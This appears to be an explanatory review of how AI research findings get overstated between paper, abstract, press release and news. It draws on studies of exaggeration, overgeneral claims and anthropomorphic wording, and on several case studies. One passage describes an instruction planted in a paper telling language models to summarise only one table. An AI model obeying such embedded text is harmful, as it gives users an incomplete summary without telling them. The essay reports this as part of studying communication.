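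These findings conflict with the easiness effect less than they seem to. Being satisfied with an explanation is different from believing a claim, and people found a complete explanation less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. In the first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to defer to experts, which matches the third part of the easiness effect. Cruz and Lombrozo see this deference as a possible benefit, because most people can't check a scientific explanation themselves.

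Writers summarising machine-learning papers should worry most about circular explanations. A sentence like "the model answers more accurately thanks to its improved attention mechanism" might satisfy many readers, although they learn little more from it than that something in the model improved. Replacing "attention mechanism" with everyday words would show how little the sentence explains. Researchers often don't know why a method works better, and when they don't, the writer should say so.

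### Is it overconfidence?

Readers who become more confident after reading something may simply have learned something. To find out whether they are overconfident, an experimenter has to measure confidence and knowledge on a common scale:

Overconfidence = confidence − knowledge

If a summary raises both confidence and knowledge by 10 points, overconfidence stays the same. If knowledge rises more than confidence, overconfidence falls, even though readers feel surer than before.

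The experiments with popular articles, climate texts and animated videos didn't test knowledge, so they can't show whether readers became overconfident. *Straight From the Scientist’s Mouth* did test knowledge, and found that both knowledge and confidence rose. But its confidence question was about making a decision, while its knowledge questions were about the content of the study, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure overconfidence.

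Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025) made the comparison directly in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*. Participants recruited online in the United States read either a 1,141-word text about natural selection, adapted from a biology textbook, or an equally long text about comets. They rated their confidence about natural selection before and after reading, on scales up to 100. In the second of three experiments, all 452 participants then took a 24-question test on applying the theory to anteaters, whales, cacti and mosquitoes.

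Confidence rose by 11.9 points among people who had read about natural selection and by 1.1 points among those who had read about comets. The natural selection group also answered more test questions correctly, 12.0 compared with 10.0, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The natural selection group was overconfident by 16.6 points and the comet group by 13.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, with 450 new participants, test scores rose by 12 percentage points after the natural selection text, while confidence rose by about 5 points.

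People were too sure of themselves before they read anything, and an accessible text did not make this measurably worse. That is reassuring, but the estimate from the second experiment is imprecise enough to be compatible with an increase in overconfidence of nearly 8 points. The comparison was with an unrelated text, not a technical one about natural selection, so it can't show whether an easy text is worse than a difficult one. The accessible text was also a favourable case, because it was a careful textbook passage more than five times as long as an ICML summary. A confidence rating of 60 isn't quite a prediction of getting 60% of the questions right, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the overall level of overconfidence.

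Withall and colleagues also tested three ways to bring confidence into line with knowledge:

- A closing paragraph warned readers that the topic was complex and that most non-experts don't grasp it well. Their confidence rose by 11.8 points, compared with 13.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Taking the test before reading reduced overconfidence from 19.0 to 11.1 points. It did so by improving people's later scores, not by making them more modest.
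- Telling people their score on the first test, along with the average score, reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 3.8. Among people who took the test without learning their score, it hardly changed.

Cruz and Lombrozo similarly found that when people tried to explain a phenomenon themselves after reading a circular explanation with jargon, their satisfaction with the original fell by 0.42 points. Only 22% of the explanations they wrote contained any jargon, so most people had been satisfied by terms they couldn't or didn't use. Trying to answer a follow-up question also reduced the appeal of the jargon. Both methods work by making readers discover what they don't know, whereas a warning only alerts them to the possibility. Two or three questions beside a lay summary could do the same, though probably few people would answer them.

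In Cruz and Lombrozo's study, other participants rated people's explanations more highly than the writers had expected, whether or not the writers had read jargon. This contradicted their prediction that reading jargon would make people overrate their own explanations. But people who had read jargon and then left it out of their explanations were poor at predicting how good others would find them, until they had tried to write one. This finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it suggests that people can misjudge their own abilities without being overconfident on average.

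In research on lay summaries, perhaps the best evidence of false confidence comes from the German trial *How to Put It Plainly?*, where a glossary made readers feel they understood more without improving their scores. But that trial, like the others, tested whether people knew what a text says or how something works, whereas the easiness effect is mainly about judging whether a claim is true. None of the experiments described here measured whether readers' confidence matched their ability to tell sound studies from unsound ones.

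### When more trust is justified

Trusting a claim more is good if the claim is true and the summary accurately describes how strong the evidence is. *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* leaves open whether or when its readers' greater trust was justified. That depends on the studies they read about as well as on how they read.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 published results are sound, and that readers of the abstracts give each one a 60% chance of being true. If lay summaries raise this to 70%, readers' beliefs are on average closer to the truth. If only 50 of the results are sound, the same increase takes them further away. Either way, readers are no better at telling which results are sound, and there is no reason to expect that making a text easier to read would, by itself, help them do so.

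Whether readers should want an expert's help depends on what they plan to do. Someone curious about how a program recognises birds can manage without it, but a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system needs it, however clear the summary is. It also matters whom readers trust. Researchers write ICML's lay summaries themselves, so a reader who finds one credible is already relying on experts, though ones with an interest in the result. Only the second and third parts of the easiness effect involve readers relying on their own judgment.

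Readers' trust in a text can rise without justification. In an experiment reported in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed scientific texts from one to the next about a hundred times. People found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original had been cautious or assertive, although the evidence behind the claims hadn't changed. They also rated the final versions' level of confidence as more appropriate, with the average rating for the cautious text rising from 3.72 to 4.74 out of 7. The experiment shows how little readers can tell from wording alone about how much certainty a result deserves. It didn't test the effect of ease specifically, since the systems could change the texts in many ways.

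## Where does overstatement enter between the experiment and the headline?

A machine-learning result may pass from experiment to paper, abstract, press release and news story before the public hears of it. At each step someone rewords the claim and can make it stronger than it was in the previous version.

Suppose a language model gave the right diagnosis slightly more often than a group of doctors on 50 written cases. If the difference could be due to chance, saying that the result shows the model is better overstates its certainty. "AI diagnoses better than doctors" overstates its scope, since the experiment covered one model and 50 cases on paper. Calling the result a revolution in medicine overstates its importance. Writing that the model "understands" patients attributes to it a human trait that the test didn't measure.

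Researchers have measured all of these, but mostly at different steps and in different fields. No study appears to have followed a sample of AI results from paper to press release to news story, though several have done this for health research.

### Tracing exaggeration in health news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examines the 462 press releases on health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. The researchers matched each release with the research paper behind it and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all, and coded how strong the claims in each text were.

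They looked for advice to change one's behaviour, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals or cells. They ranked causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" ranks highest. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the strongest one in the paper, whether or not the paper's own claims were justified.

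In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. The table shows both sets of results.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after a faithful release | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release |
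|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 2011 | 40% | 17% | 58% |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51% | 60% | 49% |
| Cause and effect, 2011 | 33% | 18% | 81% |
| Cause and effect, 2014–15 | 27% | 16% | 82% |
| Animals to people, 2011 | 36% | 10% | 86% |
| Animals to people, 2014–15 | 21% | 9% | 72% |

For causal claims in 2011, Sumner and colleagues found exaggeration in about 81% of news stories when the press release exaggerated and about 18% when it did not, which makes it about four and a half times as likely. They report an odds ratio of 20, which compares odds of about 81 to 19 with odds of about 18 to 82 and does not mean that exaggeration was 20 times as frequent.

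Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories in 2011, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. Scientists share responsibility with press officers because they normally approve the releases. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own press releases were exaggerated.

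The study is correlational, so it can't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration. Some results may be easy to exaggerate. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer and a journalist could each independently report the link as a cause. But other research has found that science journalists rely heavily on press releases, so copying is probably a large part of the explanation.

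The replication confirmed the pattern for causal claims and for conclusions about people, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a journalist reports the chocolate study and adds that readers shouldn't eat too much chocolate, the coding scheme counts this as exaggeration because the advice wasn't in the paper.

The share of releases that presented animal research as if it were about people fell from 36% to 21%. In the meantime, most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about their animal research, including in press releases. The researchers think some of the earlier releases left out the animals to avoid revealing where the laboratories were, in which case not all of this exaggeration was hype.

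*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that exaggerated causal claims in press releases fell after the 2014 study appeared, although the timing alone can't show that the study caused the fall. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined press releases from scientific journals and reports broadly similar results to those for university releases.

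Exaggeration seemed to gain the universities little extra news coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same was true of every other comparison in the two studies. But all six differences favoured the exaggerated releases, and the margins of error were wide enough to allow for gains of 20 percentage points or more. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, which found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. A modest benefit is therefore still plausible.

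### Do papers claim more than their experiments support?

Comparing news coverage only with the paper misses any exaggeration in the paper itself. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore expect their figures to be underestimates. In machine learning, *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for exaggeration within papers by comparing what authors claim at the start with the evidence they present later.

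The researchers collected 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the field's main conferences. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims that the papers' authors made about their own work in abstracts and introductions. The models then searched the rest of each paper, including its tables and figures, for evidence bearing on each claim, and scored the claim from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (clearly beyond it). A claim can score high because, for instance, the experiments were too limited or the paper left out important details of the method.

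The models scored each claim first from the paper alone and then again with each of the paper's peer reviews. Adding a review raised the score in 51% of cases and lowered it in 33%, but the average rise was only 0.03. So the reviews made the models' scoring slightly more severe but rarely changed it much.

To check the scores, two people with doctoral-level training rated 30 of the claims. Agreement between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is enough to show that the scores are meaningful, but 30 claims are too few to show how reliable any particular claim's score is.

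The scores also can't be used to estimate how common overstatement is in machine learning, because James and colleagues used only papers to which all the reviewers had given the same overall score. The excluded papers may well include many of the most exaggerated ones. The method also assumes that the evidence in the paper is sound. If the answers to a test had leaked into a model's training data, a claim of near-perfect accuracy would look well supported. Comparing texts can't detect experiments that the authors ran and didn't report, either.

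### Promotional words in abstracts

A cruder approach is to count words that stress how new, important or rigorous the work is. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that NeurIPS abstracts used 1.10 such words per 100 in 2015 and 1.69 in 2024. The rate rose more slowly in papers outside machine learning. In a computer science abstract of average length, about 156 words, the NeurIPS increase is roughly one extra word of this kind.

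The trend isn't unique to machine learning. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted 139 such terms in the abstracts of 17 million journal articles and found an increase since 2000 in all 23 fields they examined. The increase accelerated after 2023, when researchers began to use AI writing tools widely. Words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "showcases", were especially common in computer science abstracts. AI tools may therefore have made authors' language more promotional, but the trend began long before authors had these tools.

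These counts measure tone, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues' list includes "robust" and "efficient". In machine learning, a robust system is one that keeps working when its inputs change, and authors often call a method efficient because they have measured how much computing it needs. If more researchers study robustness, the count goes up even if nobody has exaggerated. A sentence like "language models fail at clinical diagnosis" contains no promotional words, but it can be a serious overstatement.

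### How the scope of a result disappears

That sentence is close to one in Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), *Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state a conclusion about AI or language models in general, instead of about the particular models tested.

To show how this happens, they describe an imaginary but typical study in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, on medical diagnosis. The researchers give it no worked examples, no way to reason at length before answering, no tools and no web access. In the abstract they write "LLMs [large language models] fail at clinical diagnosis". The following weekend a newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both concludes that AI can't diagnose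 patients.

The missing nine-word qualifier is "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search". The authors tested one small model under these restrictions but made a claim about all language models. The journalist then widened the claim from language models to AI, which was a much smaller step.

Even a careful journalist might not be able to correct this. Only 2.2% of abstracts of papers that tested models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was switched on. The figure was 21.2% in the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, so reading the whole paper would usually not settle the matter either.

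The estimate of 52.5% needs some explanation, because nobody read all the abstracts. A language model read them and labelled about 42% as making a general claim. Two people also labelled a sample, and their agreed labels for 231 papers served as the standard. Measured against it, the model caught about three quarters of the general claims and wrongly flagged about one in 20 of the others. If *p* is the true share of general claims, the model should flag

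0.75*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

of all abstracts. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives a *p* of about 0.53. Gringras and Salahshoor use a more elaborate version of the same correction. The answer also depends on whose judgment one takes as the standard, since the labels of one person alone would give 50.2% and those of the other 58.6%.

The share of human-labelled papers that make general claims rose from 42% of those published between 2022 and 2024 to 60% of those from 2025 and 2026.

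But a general claim isn't always an overstatement. The audit counts an abstract based on a dozen leading models the same as one based on GPT-4o mini alone, although the first gives much better grounds for generalising. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. The 52.5% is best read as the share of abstracts that don't tell readers how broadly the conclusion applies.

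Overstatement matters more when the models tested are out of date, and they often are. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about eight points. But most papers don't report when the tests took place, so the researchers who calculated this figure usually had to assume a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

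### Failures can be overgeneralised too

The imaginary diagnosis study exaggerates a failure, whereas people who worry about hype tend to watch for exaggerated successes. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects real examples of exaggerated failures from research on language processing. In a well-known 2017 experiment, Jia and Liang inserted distracting material into the passages of a reading test, and the best system they studied dropped from 81 points out of 100 to 39. Other researchers kept citing this result as a weakness of current systems in general, although by 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages.

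Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design got 96% right. Anyone who reviews such a literature ends up comparing the successes of the latest models with the failures of older ones. These models are now old by the field's standards, but the problem remains because it takes time to analyse a model's weaknesses, and companies release new models in the meantime.

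Researchers also sometimes build a test from questions that a particular model has answered wrongly, so that model scores zero however capable it is, and similar models do badly too. Bowman found papers that cited low scores on such tests as evidence of what language models can't do, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

Bowman suggests that some researchers emphasise limitations because they hope to discourage companies from using harmful systems. This can backfire, because a company that sees a system working well has little reason to listen to someone who claimed it doesn't work, even when that person correctly warns that it is biased.

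Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how close the tested models were to the best available model. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer, well within the margin of error. Readers therefore have equal reason to ask which model the researchers tested, whether a headline is about what AI can or can't do.

### From the paper to the news

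Of the studies that include AI research, *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to Sumner and colleagues' method. It compared about 800 findings in papers with the matching sentences in news stories or tweets. Fewer than 170 of the pairs came from computer science, which includes much besides machine learning. People with at least a first degree in the relevant field rated how certain each version sounded and judged which was more general, among other things.

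In computer science, the public version sounded more certain than the paper in 43.5% of pairs, compared with about 30% in biology, medicine and psychology. It added a causal claim that wasn't in the paper in 18.5% of pairs, also a higher rate than in the other fields. It was more general than the paper in 42.9% of pairs.

These figures look worse than they are, because many changes went the other way. The paper was more general in 30.4% of the computer science pairs. Across all four fields, the level of certainty changed in 60% of pairs and rose in 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. Some of these changes are probably noise. Raters' agreement on the certainty of computer science findings was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who disagree that much will find differences between sentences that mean the same thing. Wührl and colleagues also left out pairs with almost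 identical wording, which raises the share that changed.

A moderate shift towards broader claims remains. It was much clearer on Twitter, where 67% of the tweets across all fields were more general than the paper and 17% were more specific, compared with 43% and 29% of news stories. Tweets, headlines and 200-word summaries all have little room for qualifiers.

### Writing about systems as if they were people

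Attributions of human traits to a system are harder to count because they often depend on the verb. "The model struggles with long texts" suggests effort and frustration, while "the model's accuracy is lower on long texts" doesn't. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, measure this without a list of words to look for.

They take a sentence about a system, such as "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it", and blank out the words "the system". A language model trained to fill in missing words then estimates how likely each pronoun is to fit the gap. In English, "he" and "she" normally refer to people and "it" to things, so the score for the sentence is

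A = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

A score of 0 means human and nonhuman pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. For a whole text or collection, Cheng and colleagues average the scores of the sentences. The average in a random sample of their data was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she", so most sentences about technology don't treat it as human. To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they thought treated a system as human tended to score higher.

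Cheng and colleagues applied the score to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics and to 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, about papers in the collection. The headlines scored higher in all ten of the largest subject areas. They also scored higher than the abstracts of papers that had made the news, so the difference is not only due to journalists picking papers that were already written this way.

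A sentence can score high even when it denies AI a human trait, such as one stating that large language models "don't actually think". The word "learn" also raises the score, although it is the standard term in the field. Headline writers favour short sentences in which somebody does something, so "AI beats champion" may reflect that habit as much as any view of AI. A reader who doesn't know about the habit could still be misled.

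Researchers' own language is moving in the same direction. Scores for abstracts have risen since 2007, while those for headlines showed no significant increase. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) updates the figures for abstracts using a simpler measure, the share with at least one sentence scoring above zero. In computer science, that share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. In papers that mention language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

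The trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. By the same measure, only 11% of abstracts in a large archive of computational linguistics contained such a sentence in 2022, although Cheng and colleagues had found that this field humanises its systems more than most. The difference probably comes from which papers and words the researchers included. Ibrahim and Cheng don't regard all such language as a mistake, since comparisons with people have given researchers useful ideas. But newspaper readers may not know, as specialists do, that a model which "hallucinates" has merely produced a false statement.

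### Journalists or researchers?

Scientists often blame the press for exaggerating sound research, and they are partly right. In the British studies, between 9% and 18% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim or a conclusion about people when the press release hadn't. Headlines also humanise AI systems more than the abstracts do, and news stories about science tend to make somewhat broader claims than the papers.

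Most of the exaggeration in British health news was already in the material journalists received. AI papers often drop the scope of a result even earlier, in the abstract. Under Sumner and colleagues' method, the headline "language models fail at clinical diagnosis" would count as entirely faithful to the imaginary GPT-4o mini study, because its authors wrote the same thing. The headline would still badly misrepresent the experiment, though the newspaper had contributed almost nothing to the error. Studies that compare the news only with papers will therefore tend to make researchers look more careful than they are.

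Researchers are more likely to make claims that are too broad, and headline writers are more likely to use language that makes a program sound like a person. The evidence from computer science on overstated certainty is too noisy to assign much blame to anyone.

In health research, exaggeration in the press release was the best predictor of exaggeration in the news. Nobody appears to have compared a large sample of AI press releases with the papers behind them, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on AI. Exaggeration might well be worse in AI than in health, because many AI results come from companies whose press offices also have a product to promote.

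ICML's lay summaries resemble press releases in that the researchers approve every word and part of the purpose is to attract attention. Someone summarizing an abstract about "LLMs" will probably use the broader term "AI", and so will many language models. Checking a summary only against its abstract would miss any overstatement that appears in both.

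## What happened when particular AI results were told to the public?

Five results from 2025 and 2026 show how a claim about AI can change as it reaches the public. All five attracted unusual attention, partly because people disputed them, so they can't show how often popular accounts are inaccurate.

### ChatGPT and essay writing

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had 54 people from universities around Boston write short essays on questions from an American college entrance test. A third used ChatGPT, a third used Google without its AI answers, and a third used no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same conditions while wearing an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, whose electrodes pick up tiny voltage changes from the brain. The researchers used the recordings to calculate connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes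 are linked.

Brain connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in ChatGPT users, who also had more trouble quoting from essays they had just finished. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Former ChatGPT users, now writing without help, had lower connectivity than the no-tools group had on its second and third essays, but higher than that group had on its first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that using ChatGPT had damaged anything, though the former ChatGPT users also had the advantage of a familiar topic.

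The researchers summarised the study in three places, with different wording in each.

| Where | What the summary claims |
|---|---|
| Abstract on the preprint's web page | ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" |
| Abstract in the paper itself | "a likely decrease in learning skills" |
| The project's website | A pressing need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills" |

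Only the last fits the evidence well. The closest thing to a test of learning was asking people to quote from their own essays, which is harder for someone who has pasted in a chatbot's sentences. "Underperformed" is also an odd word for brain connectivity. Kosmyna told the reporter for Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and can mean that someone is engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

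A week after the paper appeared, TIME magazine published a story by Chow (2025) titled *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*, although the study did not test critical thinking. Chow reported that the sample was small and that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed, but also repeated the line about underperforming and wrote that ChatGPT users "got lazier". Kosmyna told Chow that the team had released the work early because it feared a policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten", and that developing brains were at the highest risk. The youngest participant was 18, so the study offers no direct evidence about children.

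A social media post by Evolving AI, an account with three million followers, went further, calling the results "terrifying" and adding misleading images, according to Dataconomy.

In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "damage" and "terrifying findings". Axios' *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025) quotes this request but uses "brain-rot" in its headline, though the story is otherwise careful about the study's limits. Kosmyna and Hauptmann also ask journalists to avoid "impact negatively", but the paper's abstract reports a likely decrease in learning skills, which is a negative impact. A journalist who had read only the abstract could have used the phrase and still reported the abstract faithfully.

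MIT Media Lab, the researchers' employer, did little to calm the coverage. Its *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* celebrates the headlines and gives the core finding as "overreliance on AI may reduce functional brain connectivity and memory recall". That sounds like a lasting effect of heavy use, but most of the evidence comes from comparing people while they were writing. The project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists seven limitations and recommends eight news outlets, including TIME, that avoided sensational claims.

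Many people had a chatbot summarise the 206-page paper. Kosmyna had expected this and added an instruction just after the abstract telling language models to read only the table below. Anyone whose chatbot followed the instruction would have got a summary of only a small part of the paper without knowing it.

TIME corrected its story on 23 June to fix a detail about which version of ChatGPT the paper named, but kept the headline. In January 2026, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study would have needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same formula, its 54 participants gave it roughly an even chance. Some comparisons by essay topic rested on two to four essays per group. The original paper also mentions up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how the researchers corrected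 for running so many.

Stanković and colleagues found places where the paper's text contradicts its data. According to the discussion section, the no-tools group was more satisfied with its essays. But that group was the least satisfied of the three in the first session, and it was less satisfied than the Google users in every session. Chow's story repeats the mistake, presumably because Chow trusted the paper. One result also weakens the broader theory that relying on tools harms people mentally, since Google users could quote from their essays as well as people who had used no tools.

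TIME told its readers what the groups did, how they differed and that the work was preliminary, but its headline was about something the researchers hadn't measured. The most cautious account of the study for a general reader was a news story in Scientific American, which *Nature* had published first. It gave readers more than the abstract does, including an explanation of what connectivity can and can't mean. It also quoted an outside neuroscientist, Adam Green, who pointed out that the fourth session involved only 18 people, who were rewriting essays on topics they had already tackled.

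### Puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Also in June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

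The models had to write out every move and could not run code. They did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of failure, the models wrote less working as the puzzles grew. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help.

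Shojaee and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities", and that this raises questions about the models' ability to reason. The abstract doesn't name the puzzles or mention that the models had no tools. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They never say outright that the models can't reason, but their title strongly suggests it.

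Many readers drew a conclusion that Shojaee and colleagues had only hinted at. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that the researchers regard the models as pattern matchers without true general reasoning, although the paper raises pattern matching only as a question. Even Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, a guide to help researchers talk to journalists, describes the paper as arguing that such models cannot think. Wilson reasonably objects that people also fail at tasks beyond a certain complexity, and nobody concludes that they don't think.

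The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025) took its headline from the abstract. The story named two of the puzzles and reported that the researchers saw the focus on puzzles as a limitation. It also quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the paper "pretty devastating", and an academic who thought the industry might be in a "cul-de-sac". The Guardian appears to have been wrong to list OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini Thinking among the models tested, because the revised paper reports results only for the smaller o3-mini and for models from Anthropic and DeepSeek. The paper's introduction mentions o3 and Gemini as examples of reasoning models, which may explain the mistake.

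The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began as a joke, and the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. It argues that the models failed for practical reasons, and one of its points was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and had marked the models wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of two of the puzzles, gives the general rule. With *N* pairs and a boat that holds *k* people, a solution exists only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. For a boat that holds three, the limit is five pairs.

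Lawsen's other main point was about output length. Apple's experiments limited a model's output to about 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, and a puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
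| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The list of moves for 15 disks is too long for a model to write out, whatever its ability. But the failures began at around eight disks, where the list would have fitted many times over. The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step. This hid the problem, because it put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the failures began. Commenters pointed out that models don't work like that. The corrected version suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

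Shojaee and colleagues responded in an appendix to their revised paper. With eight disks, models typically made their first error at around move 40 of 255, long before they could have reached their output limit. Removing the randomness from one model's output didn't prevent the failures. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain the River Crossing change by saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. Few readers would guess from this that the original puzzles were impossible.

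Meanwhile, the joke had gone viral. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen on why people took it seriously. A researcher had told Lawsen about regularly having to review conference submissions of about the same quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the reply as "an error-ridden joke". He was right, but some of the puzzles were still impossible to solve. People on both sides judged the reply by its source or by which side it helped, when they could have checked its claims one by one.

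The underlying disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm numbers. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, whose critique The Decoder reports, considers this a working understanding of the task and thinks that giving up on listing 32,767 moves shows good judgment. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, and that a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand already knows that software can do it. Both positions are reasonable. Letting a model use tools makes sense for finding out what an AI product can do, but not for studying how reliably the model carries out steps by itself.

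The Guardian accurately described the pattern of results and gave readers some strong opinions about the future of AI. Readers could have judged those opinions better if the story had explained that the models failed at listing a couple of hundred moves without a mistake and were not allowed to write a program. The cul-de-sac didn't last. Seventeen months later, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

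### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers used the company's GPT-5 model to search for work on problems that the site listed as open. It found published solutions to ten of them and partial results on others. This was useful because Bloom hadn't known about the papers, but it was a literature search, not new mathematics.

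The result was announced in a series of social media posts, with no abstract, and eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the wording changed. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, wrote accurately that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. As The Decoder explains, "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, not that nobody has solved the problem.

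Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom replied almost at once, calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references. The Decoder quotes Bloom as writing "misinterpretation" instead. Weil deleted the post. Rivals, including the head of Google DeepMind, mocked OpenAI.

Some of the commentary then went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a column for Bloomberg, told readers that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But by Bloom's account GPT-5 had produced references, which credit the people who did the work. The claim that the solutions were new came from a vice-president. Olson also took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", but one executive's misleading post is little support for that conclusion.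 A mistake in an announcement is evidence about the company's standards of communication, but it is very weak evidence about what the model can do and no evidence about the next model.

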